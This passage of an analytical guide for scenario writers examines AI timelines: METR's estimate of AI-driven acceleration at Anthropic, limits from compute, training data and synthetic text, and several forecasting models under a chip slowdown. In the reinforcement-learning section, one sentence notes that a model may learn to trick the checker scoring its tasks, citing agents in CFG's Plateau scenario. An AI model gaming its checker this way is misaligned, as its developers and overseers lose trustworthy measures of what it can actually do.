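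The result depends on which models the team includes. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR says the lower figure may be because the tests understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, which outsiders cannot check.

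METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. If the overall acceleration is 1.9-fold, AI alone accounts for a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the same figure when they moved their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. A new training method can also accelerate progress. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

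Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express, employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence, because employees answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. An earlier METR study found that AI made work only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that METR thought the study's figures were too low, since people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

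Readers have to take much of the argument on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks that a scenario writer would most like to see. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR's access did lead to at least one finding that embarrassed the company, which was that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

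A writer can still work out roughly what the acceleration implies for algorithms. Suppose test scores rise by the same amount with each doubling of effective compute, and that training compute used to grow 4.2-fold a year and algorithms used to improve threefold. If training compute is still growing at that rate, algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. They would have to improve about eightfold a year for overall progress to be 1.4 times as fast, and about 29-fold for it to be 1.9 times as fast. These figures also include gains from better data and rest on industry-wide growth rates, but they show that a modest acceleration in overall progress requires a very large one in algorithms.

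### How much of it was compute

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also run more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that once AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more compute as well. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, where R&D compute is the compute that tests researchers' ideas:

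software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

When *σ* equals 1, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.8 if AI makes labour three times as productive and R&D compute stays the same. If R&D compute also triples, progress speeds up by a factor of 3.

Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration was below 50%. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If labour and compute rose by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the 80% that METR attributes to AI, or 44% of the whole acceleration. The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic increased its R&D compute in this way. He infers this from the company's incentives, and the public version of METR's report isn't enough to confirm it or rule it out.

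For a scenario without better chips, probably the most important objection to METR's estimate is that the acceleration took place at a company whose spending on compute was growing fourfold a year. METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck, including in experiment compute, would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident and its view changed several times during the investigation. Even if METR is right, progress at a company that keeps getting more chips doesn't show what the company could do without them. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as a sign that AI might fully take over its own development in less than a year. That timeline may be realistic while compute keeps growing, but a writer should not use it unchanged in a scenario where compute stops growing.

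### Three settings for algorithms

The settings below start from threefold algorithmic progress a year. They show what happens when growth in training compute slows from 4.2-fold to 1.69-fold and growth in experiment compute slows too.

| Setting | Rule | Algorithmic gain after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of compute | Threefold every year | 243 times |
| Tied to compute | 1.5-fold every year | 7 times |
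| Accelerating on its own | First tenfold gain in 2.1 years, each later one in 14% less time | About 500 times |

The independent setting fits a world in which researchers can test ideas on small models, or in which experiments stop growing when training runs stop growing. It is the simplest choice, and it makes the effect of chips easy to see because nothing else changes.

The tied setting uses Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's proportional rule, under which algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth. When compute grows 1.69-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, it doubles 37% as often. Algorithmic progress therefore falls from threefold a year, or 1.58 doublings, to 0.58 doublings, or 1.5-fold a year.

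If compute stops growing, this rule halts algorithmic progress immediately. That is too harsh, because developers can still run experiments on the chips they already own. In Whitfill and Wu's equation, with *a* set to 0.5 and research effort frozen, algorithms would improve 2.4-fold in the first year and still 1.4-fold in the fifth, for a total gain of about 14-fold over five years. A writer who freezes compute should therefore let algorithmic progress fade over several years.

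The accelerating setting uses Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 for the returns on efficiency and assumes that AI does practically all the research. At that value the acceleration is mild, and a thousandfold gain takes 5.5 years instead of 6.3. At the top of his range, 2.52, each tenfold gain takes a quarter as long as the one before, and a thousandfold gain takes 2.7 years. At the bottom, 0.45, progress slows, and the second tenfold gain would take about 35 years. The writer should choose a value and defend it, since "acceleration" could describe the results at either 1.07 or 2.52.

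With any value above 1, the formula produces unlimited progress in a finite time, so the scenario needs another limit, which training time provides. Lifland and colleagues changed their model because most software improvements take effect only after a new training run, which makes extremely fast takeoffs less likely. A scenario could require at least a few months of training between one generation of AI researchers and the next.

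The starting rate needs a separate check. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 implied that algorithms were improving about eightfold a year. Starting from that rate, the independent setting gives a gain of about 33,000-fold over five years and the tied setting about 45-fold. A scenario that begins in 2030 also needs an account of what happened to the rate before then, because AI might be doing much more of the research by the time chips stop improving.

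Two scenarios that differ only in their chips have to use the same rule for algorithmic progress. Under the tied rule, algorithms improve threefold a year in the scenario where compute keeps growing 4.2-fold a year and 1.5-fold in the one where it slows, and the writer should count that difference as an effect of the chips. Evidence for choosing between the tied and independent rules could come from a capable developer whose compute stays flat for a year or two, perhaps because of export controls or a lack of money. If its models kept improving nearly as fast as its rivals' without copying them, the independent rule would look more likely.

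## Setting the limit on data

A developer may have enough money, chips and electricity for a training run but not enough text for the model to learn from. To check a scenario for this, the writer compares the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the run needs with the number the developer could collect or generate. In English, 100 tokens come to about 80 words.

### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text people have written. They started with Google's search index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

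250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All three inputs are uncertain, so the team drew values for them at random many times. This gave a median stock of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Filtering experiments suggest that, after removing duplicates, only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on. Developers could also train on the same text several times, which the team treated as multiplying the stock by up to five. The two adjustments bring the estimate to about 400 trillion tokens.

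The largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The team combined this trend with a projection based on compute and estimated 2028 as the median year in which one training run would use the whole stock. Epoch AI, where several of the researchers worked, gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Fortune (2024) reports that the first version of the forecast had high-quality text running out in 2026, and that developers have since learned to make better use of the data they have.

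Published dataset sizes have fallen behind the trend, which would have reached about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. The largest dataset in Tramel's list of open-weight models is still the 40 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, from April 2025. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 33 trillion for the largest model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, gives 22 trillion for four of them and about 15 trillion for the largest.

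This is weak evidence that text is running out. DeepSeek's model took about 10²⁵ operations to train, a fiftieth as many as the largest runs of 2024 used, so its developers were probably limited more by compute than by text. The companies with the largest runs mostly keep their dataset sizes secret.

### How much text a run needs

In 2022, researchers worked out how best to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. As Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, recount, a model called Chinchilla outperformed one with four times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Both took a similar amount of compute, but Chinchilla learned from four times as much text. With *C* for training compute, *N* for parameters and *D* for tokens, the compute-optimal rule is

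*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*, with *D* ≈ 20 × *N*

Replacing *N* with *D*/20 gives *C* = 0.3 × *D*², so

*D* ≈ √(3.3 × *C*)

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about the size of the largest in 2024, therefore needs about 41 trillion tokens. A run with 100 times the compute needs only 10 times as much text, because the model also becomes 10 times as large. That is about 410 trillion tokens, roughly the whole stock that Villalobos and colleagues estimated.

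Developers now use far more text per parameter. The table combines figures from Epoch AI with calculations from the two 2026 reports. Active parameters are those a model uses for any one token, and in many recent models they are only a small part of the total.

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
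| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 14.8 trillion | 400 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion | 484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion | about 670 |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | 2026 | 15.1 trillion | about 640 |

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025. One reason is that a smaller model is cheaper to run, so developers keep training it past the point where a larger one would have learned more from the same compute. For any ratio *r* of tokens to parameters, the text needed is

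*D* = √(*r* × *C* / 6)

At 400 tokens per parameter, the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations needs about 180 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that a fivefold increase in tokens per parameter would bring the data shortage forward by a year.

The comparison with Chinchilla exaggerates the change, however, because Chinchilla used all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 21 tokens per parameter if all 1.6 trillion parameters are counted, almost exactly the old ratio. Parameters that are inactive for a given token still contribute something to the model's performance. The K2-Horizon team found that a model with 36 billion parameters, under 5 billion of them active, nearly matched an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. A scenario should state whether it counts total or active parameters, and apply the compute formula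 to active parameters.

### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out what a repeated token is worth. One model read 44 billion tokens four times, and its prediction error was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model that read 178 billion different tokens once. Further passes helped less, and after about 16 they added very little. With *U* for the number of different tokens, their formula is roughly

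effective tokens = *U* + 15 × *U* × (1 − e⁻ᵏ), where *k* = (passes − 1)/15

Training on the same text four times is worth as much as training once on 3.7 times as much text, and sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much. Since the text a training run needs grows with the square root of its compute, four passes would support a run with about 14 times as much compute as one pass would.

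Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, are less optimistic about heavy repetition. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as new text in their experiments. They then looked for the number of passes at which repeated tokens were worth, on average, half as much as new ones:

passes ≈ 2.7 × (*D*/*N*)^0.24

This gives between five and six passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300. Models learned much less when they read one part of the text several times in a row before moving on to the next.

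In Muennighoff's formula, extra passes over the same text may stop helping but never make a model worse. But Chai and Xiong found that about a quarter of the runs they could compare ended up worse than a single pass over the same text. With 500 million unique tokens, they predict the best result from a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes, after which more compute makes the model worse. Muennighoff's team also saw models get worse, but expected better training methods to prevent it. Both teams worked with models far smaller than today's largest, so a scenario can reasonably assume four passes, but assuming sixteen is risky. Villalobos and colleagues' figure of 400 trillion tokens already includes repetition, so multiplying it by four would count the repetition twice.

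### Synthetic text

Developers can also use one model to write or rewrite training text for another. Meta used no synthetic text from other models in the main training of Llama 3.1 in 2024. By late 2025, according to Tramel, the dataset for Trinity Large contained over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 17 trillion tokens. About 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens in the K2-Horizon dataset are synthetic.

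Experiments suggest that synthetic text works best as an addition to human text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports tests on models with a billion parameters. Training on synthetic text alone was no better than training on ordinary web pages, and much worse than training on a mixture of the two. When the synthetic text was rewritten web pages, mixtures containing 33% and 67% of it performed about the same. When it was newly generated textbooks, the 33% mixture beat web pages alone after about 20 billion tokens, but the 67% mixture was worse than web pages alone.

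Rewriting can also rescue text that developers would otherwise discard. *From Data to Device* (2026), a report on a small German model, describes using another model to rewrite 84 billion tokens of poor web text as textbooks and blog posts, which produced 73 billion tokens. A model trained only on the rewritten text did as well as models trained on better originals. If this worked for the whole web, the usable share could rise well above 40%, but rewriting adds few new facts.

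The main danger is that models trained repeatedly on other models' output can write more uniformly and lose rare information, a problem known as model collapse. DeepSeek removes mass-produced automatic text from its web data for this reason. The K2-Horizon team varied many features of its prompts independently, which gave 66 billion possible combinations for programming tasks alone. Repetitive text compresses better, so the team checked variety by compressing the results. Its final synthetic text compressed about as well as natural text. However, the team did not check most of the mathematical answers or run the generated code. It argues that one wrong step in a document does little harm because the model still learns from the rest.

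Producing synthetic text takes compute. A model needs about 2 operations per parameter to read or write a token, compared with 6 to learn from it. The German team used a rewriting model with 8 billion parameters, so rewriting took about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. Training a model with 2.7 billion parameters for one pass over the result takes only 1.2 × 10²¹. For a model with 49 billion active parameters, the same rewriting would add only about 12% to the compute used for training. Rewriting adds much more when the model producing the text must be as capable as the one trained on it and most of the text is discarded. If the two models are the same size and one document in ten is kept, writing the text takes over three times as much compute as learning from it.

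### Learning by doing tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that succeeded more likely. The developer needs an environment for the model to act in and a reliable way to score the result. The K2-Horizon team trained separate copies of its largest model in five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. The copies worked with a search engine, a simulated user or a sandbox (an isolated computer system). A checker scored what they did, and the team then merged the copies into one model.

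This avoids the limit on human text but has other limits. When the team trained its smallest model on mathematics, the model's answers became too uniform, so the team had to alternate mathematics with programming. Two other small models tended to repeat themselves endlessly after training on long tasks. Checkers are also easier to build for some work than for others. Villalobos and colleagues note that generated data has worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where software can verify an answer, but that it was unclear whether it would work in other fields. Even where a checker exists, a model may learn to trick it, as the agents do in CFG's Plateau scenario.

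Long tasks also use a lot of compute. Suppose a model with 49 billion active parameters attempts 100,000 tasks 100 times each, and each attempt takes a million tokens. The attempts alone need about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training took. If the tasks were ten times as long, the attempts would need about as much compute as that training. A scenario in which AI learns to do month-long projects this way should include enough chips for the attempts.

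### Data from users

AI companies could also get data from people's use of their models. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than any dataset in the table. Most of this text is the models' own writing, though, and the new information is in what users ask, correct and accept. This information may be growing quickly, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Unlike web text, records of use belong to particular companies, so a scenario that relies on them should give the company with the most users an advantage.

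Private messages and closed social media hold perhaps another two quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using them would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and they expect the text to be of poor quality and its use to bring legal challenges and serious violations of privacy. Paying people to write is hardly practical either. Ten million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, but their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

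### What slower hardware does to the data limit

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that data will be the true limit on AI because the web grows roughly linearly, while compute grows exponentially and is effectively unbounded. The claim about compute is much weaker if chips stop improving.

Under the compute-optimal rule, 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute requires about twice as much text each year. If compute grows only 1.69-fold a year, the need for text grows 1.3-fold. A hundredfold increase in compute, which requires ten times as much text, then takes almost nine years instead of a little over three. New sources also last longer, so the private text that would extend the supply by a year and a half at the faster pace would extend it by about five years.

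Compute can partly replace missing text, but only in large amounts. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models on only 100 million different tokens. They cut prediction error by more than half by making the models larger and repeating the text, which took about 7,000 times as much compute. A developer with few new chips could not do this on a large scale.

Synthetic text would also cost more than if chips kept improving. If price-performance continues to improve by 49% a year, the cost of generating a given dataset falls to about a seventh in five years. If it stops improving, the cost falls only when better algorithms let a smaller model do the job. Running models for customers also stays expensive, which gives developers a reason to train smaller models on more text. If the ratio of tokens to parameters rises fourfold, a training run with the same compute needs twice as much text, which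 would cancel part of the delay.

### Settings and signposts

The settings below are illustrations. They assume that 100 trillion tokens of human text, about a fifth of the web estimate, are good enough to use, and that developers train on all of it four times. For simplicity, the settings count repeated tokens as worth as much as new ones.

| Setting | Tokens for one run | Largest run at 20 tokens per parameter | Largest run at 400 |
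|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 400 trillion | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Half synthetic | 800 trillion | 2 × 10²⁹ | 10²⁸ |
| Generated | No fixed limit for work that software can check | Set by compute | Set by compute |

The half-synthetic setting is the best default, since the K2-Horizon and Trinity datasets are already close to it. At the old ratio of tokens to parameters, it allows a run as large as the one Epoch AI considered possible by 2030, so the supply of text would hardly limit training before then. At 400 tokens per parameter, the largest possible run is only about 20 times the largest of 2024. The ratio therefore deserves more attention than the exact stock of text.

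In the generated setting, the half-synthetic limit should still apply to work that has no reliable checker. AI in such a scenario might improve quickly at programming but slowly at legal or political judgement. The writer should also subtract the compute used to generate text and attempt tasks from the compute available for training.

A published dataset with well over 50 trillion tokens of mostly human text would be evidence against an early shortage. If developers started reporting eight or ten passes over their best text, that would suggest they were running short. Another sign is the gap between AI's performance on work that software can check and on work that it cannot. METR has already found AI weaker at tasks that need judgment, though a lack of data is only one possible cause. If the gap kept widening while compute grew, a data limit would become a more likely explanation.

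## Turning the limits into dates

A writer can use limits on chips, money, electricity, algorithms and data to estimate how fast compute can grow. Dating an event, such as AI completing a month-long project on its own, also requires a model of how AI's abilities depend on compute. In all the published models, slower hardware growth means later dates, but the length of the delay differs by years between models, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about whether AI can speed up its own development.

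### The proportional rule

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive a rule that the time horizon grows in proportion to research compute. Research compute is the computation a developer uses for experiments and training, but not for serving customers. Under this rule, if research compute doubles half as often, so does the time horizon.

The derivation starts from the observations that METR's time horizon grew at a steady exponential rate from 2019 to 2025 and that OpenAI's research compute did roughly the same from 2018 to 2025. OpenAI doesn't publish its research compute, so the team estimated the company's spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data. To convert dollars into operations, the team had to guess which chips OpenAI had used, what they cost and how busy they were.

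The time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the gain from better algorithms *A*. When two quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add up. If a 1% rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by *q*%, then

growth in time horizon = *q* × (growth in *C* + growth in *A*)

Algorithms improve because developers run experiments. With *E* for experiment compute and *θ* for a constant, the team uses a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

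yearly improvement in *A* = *θ* × *A*ᵃ × *E*ᵐ

This resembles Whitfill and Wu's equation, but with compute as the only input to research. If *a* is below 1, steady growth in experiments leads to steady growth in algorithms, because the extra experiments just make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The two rates settle into a fixed ratio *k*:

growth in *A* = *k* × growth in *E*, where *k* = *m*/(1 − *a*)

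Finally, the team assumes that developers always split research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, so that *C* and *E* grow equally fast. This gives the rule:

growth in time horizon = *q* × (1 + *k*) × growth in research compute

The team estimates *q* at about 0.45 and takes a value of about 0.95 for *k* from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, ten times as much research compute makes algorithms about 9 times as good and effective compute about 90 times as large, which lengthens the time horizon almost eightfold. OpenAI's history suggests nearly tenfold, because its time horizon and its research compute grew at almost the same rate. The forecast uses this historical ratio directly:

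future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Leaving out researchers makes little difference. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. The team calculates that if staff kept growing at that rate while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. If investors cut both budgets together, the original rule would hold.

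The rule also describes the rate at which growth eventually settles, but a sudden slowdown in compute growth takes time to have its full effect on algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months if compute keeps growing as fast as it has. In their equation, the half-life is inversely proportional to the growth rate of experiment compute. If it is six months when compute grows 4.2-fold a year, it is about 16 months when compute grows 1.69-fold. In a scenario where chips and spending both stall, the rule therefore exaggerates the delay during the first few years.

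### The test on Llama and Qwen

The forecast depends on *q* staying the same as compute grows. If it does, the time horizons of models that share the same algorithms should form a straight line when plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales. The team checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families of models that each come in several sizes. It inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other tests. It also measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

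This produced 30 data points. The team fitted a separate line for each combination of model family and test but gave all the lines the same slope. The shared-slope R² was 0.906, where 1 would mean every point lay exactly on its line.

The largest models fell somewhat below the lines, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the largest model had far less text per parameter than the smallest. To correct for this, the team used the Chinchilla formula to estimate how accurately each model predicts text, then to estimate the least compute that could have achieved the same accuracy. With this adjusted compute, R² rose to 0.949.

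The data cover about four orders of magnitude of training compute but only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider them decisive. The test also leaves out the more disputed half of the rule, that more experiments lead to better algorithms, because the algorithms are the same within each family.

Even the slope is uncertain. The team used it to estimate the rate of algorithmic progress and got 3.5-fold a year, close to the usual estimate, but with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

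### What OpenAI's spending plans imply

To project future compute, the team used OpenAI's forecast of its computing costs up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. The team assumed growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029 to 2030 rate. On this path, research compute grows about as fast as before until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that.

The AI models then reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than the trend implies. The delay for a one-week time horizon at 50% reliability is only about two years.

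OpenAI's forecast is more than a year old, and it shows the company's planned purchases rather than what suppliers could build. A slowdown around 2028 is still plausible, since SemiAnalysis expects world spending on accelerators to grow only slowly after that year. Epoch AI estimates that a developer would need a new cutting-edge chip factory once its investment reached about $300 billion, and that building one takes four to five years.

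For a scenario about the end of Moore's law, the projection's most important assumption is that price-performance keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. The projected delay comes entirely from slower growth in spending, so a stall in chip improvement would lengthen it. If a developer's spending grows by 10% a year and price-performance improves by 49% a year, the developer's compute grows by 64% a year. With the same growth in spending but no improvement in chips, compute grows by only 10% a year, and under the proportional rule the time horizon doubles about a fifth as often.

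The team also built a web app that turns any path of compute into a path of time horizons. A user can enter the path in operations or in dollars, but the app converts dollars to operations on the assumption that chips keep improving. A writer whose scenario ends Moore's law must therefore enter operations.

### Why harder milestones slip further

A slowdown doesn't affect anything that happens before it begins. Suppose that growth slows in year *T* to a fraction *s* of its old rate, and that the old trend would have reached a milestone in a later year *M*. Then

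delay = (*M* − *T*) × (1/*s* − 1)

If growth halves in 2030, a milestone due in 2029 still arrives in 2029, but one due in 2031 arrives in 2032 and one due in 2034 arrives in 2038. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate.

The projected delays show roughly how severe a slowdown Whitfill and colleagues projected. A working month is about four times as long as a working week, so the time horizon has to double twice to go from a week to a month. Two doublings took 14 months on the old trend. In the projection, the delay grows by about two years between these milestones, so the same progress takes about 38 months, and the time horizon grows at a little over a third of its old rate. These figures are approximate because the delays are rounded to whole years.

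Higher reliability has the same effect as greater difficulty. From the curve that it fits to each AI model's results, METR (2026) can calculate the time horizon at any success rate *p*. With *b* for the steepness of the curve,

horizon at success rate *p* = 50% horizon × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)¹ᐟᵇ

If *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length two doublings later. The 98% horizon is 1/49 of the 50% horizon, so it reaches that length more than five doublings later. METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are costly or hard to detect. In a scenario, AI might therefore write month-long software projects before the slowdown but not run a power grid unsupervised until many years after it.

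The delays could also be longer than the main projection suggests. The Llama and Qwen data fit slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, if each increase in compute helps a little less than the one before. Under that assumption, one-week tasks arrive seven years late instead of two, though such a small improvement in fit is only weak evidence for it. If returns to compute were instead increasing, the delays would be shorter than the main projection suggests.

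*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, makes the more extreme argument that developers can't keep increasing their spending at the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success, and that natural text will run out at around the same time. Repeating this decade's growth in training compute would then take until about 2050. If AI narrowly missed an important threshold in 2030, reaching it could take decades. This is a useful premise for a slow scenario, but it holds only if new training methods add little and AI contributes little to research.

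### A faster starting trend

The projection started from a time horizon that doubled every seven months. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo put the current doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5, down from 5.5. A faster trend can bring a milestone forward to before the slowdown, in which case the slowdown doesn't delay it.

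A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.8 doublings beyond the 12-hour horizon that Opus 4.6 reached in early 2026. AI would reach it in spring 2028 if the horizon doubles every seven months. If it doubles every four months, AI would get there in spring 2027, when OpenAI's spending would still be growing quickly. At the faster rate, even a working year, about 2,000 hours, would be reached in summer 2028. These figures extend the trend far beyond what METR's older tasks could reliably measure, and they apply to test tasks, not real work.

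The faster trend may not last. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suggested that developers had sped up progress by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning since 2024. Under this explanation, they can no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly once it accounts for most of their training compute, and the time horizon then returns to its long-run growth rate. A writer who accepts this would use the four-month doubling time for a year or two at most.

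If AI itself caused the acceleration, the proportional rule has a deeper problem. It assumes that only experiment compute improves algorithms, so even a million AI researchers would add nothing without more chips. This assumption rules out a software-only acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and consider their model valid only until such an acceleration begins. Researchers still disagree about how strongly compute limits algorithmic progress, but METR's finding that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic counts against the strict version of the assumption.

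### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote *AI 2027*, includes AI's contribution to research in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). The model divides the path to superintelligence into three stages.

The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a leading developer's programming. The team guesses what time horizon this requires and converts that into an amount of effective compute. The model then simulates when a developer will reach that amount. Slower growth in compute and staff pushes the date back, while AI's help with research brings it forward. The team also expects each doubling of the time horizon to need less extra effective compute than the one before. It reasons that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never produces.

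The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace all the human researchers. It needs research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence.

The core of the model is roughly

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput depends on both programming labour and experiment compute. The median estimate of the elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.87, so even unlimited programming labour can't make up for a lack of chips. Better research taste gets around this limit because a developer learns more from each experiment.

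In 38% of the simulations run with Lifland's settings, improvements in taste alone make AI progress faster and faster after AI has taken over all the research. In the median case, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. If the first doubling took three months, the tenth would take more than 15, and all ten would take six and a half years. Compute also grows in the model, which shortens these times. Some simulated intelligence explosions fizzle out and need more chips to reach superintelligence, so a hardware stall could matter far more in the third stage than in the first.

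The revision of the model behind *AI 2027* gives a rough idea of how hardware affects its dates. With median settings, the original model predicted a superhuman coder, a more demanding version of the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The revised version, the AI Futures Model, predicted one in December 2031. About one year of the difference came from assuming slower growth in compute and staff, and another year from counting experiment compute as an input to research. Most of the rest came from changes in how the model treats research automation. A complete stall in chips would presumably delay the date by more than a year, since compute still grows in the revised model.

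The team's forecasts have since moved earlier. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave median dates for an Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, they all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slowed AI down. If they are right, a chip stall that begins in 2030 will come too late to delay it. But in August, Lifland also gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070, and Halstead a 10% chance of it arriving after January 2050. Hardware matters most in those slow futures, so a scenario about the end of Moore's law might reasonably start from one of them.

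In August the team introduced a simpler forecast based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This calculation has no term for chips, so a writer who wants to change the hardware needs the full model. AI Futures Project says compute trends can alter the growth of effective compute in that model.

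The model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, rather than treating data separately. In December 2025 Lifland moved his own median for the Automated Coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because data might be harder to get than the model assumes.

### A simpler model with automation

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa objects that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and depends too much on one of them, which sets how quickly doublings of the time horizon get easier. Changing it can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, a bigger difference than any of the hardware effects above. A writer comparing two versions of a scenario should keep this parameter the same in both, because a change in it could easily hide the effect of the chips.

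Kwa's own model has eight parameters and doesn't use the time horizon. With *f* for the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, *X* for effective compute, *X*₅₀ for the level at which AI can do half of them, and *v* for the speed of automation,

*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*X* / *X*₅₀)ᵛ

When AI does a fraction *f* of the tasks, people work only on the rest, which multiplies the effect of their labour by 1/(1 − *f*). This factor is 2 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does 99%. Labour and compute together determine how fast software improves, and better software increases effective compute again. Kwa assumes that AI never automates every task.

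His compute path already includes a slowdown. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, and then its growth slows gradually to 1.25-fold in 2058. Human staff doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year. The median date for 99% automation is still 2032. In most simulations, AI software is between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035 as it was at the start.

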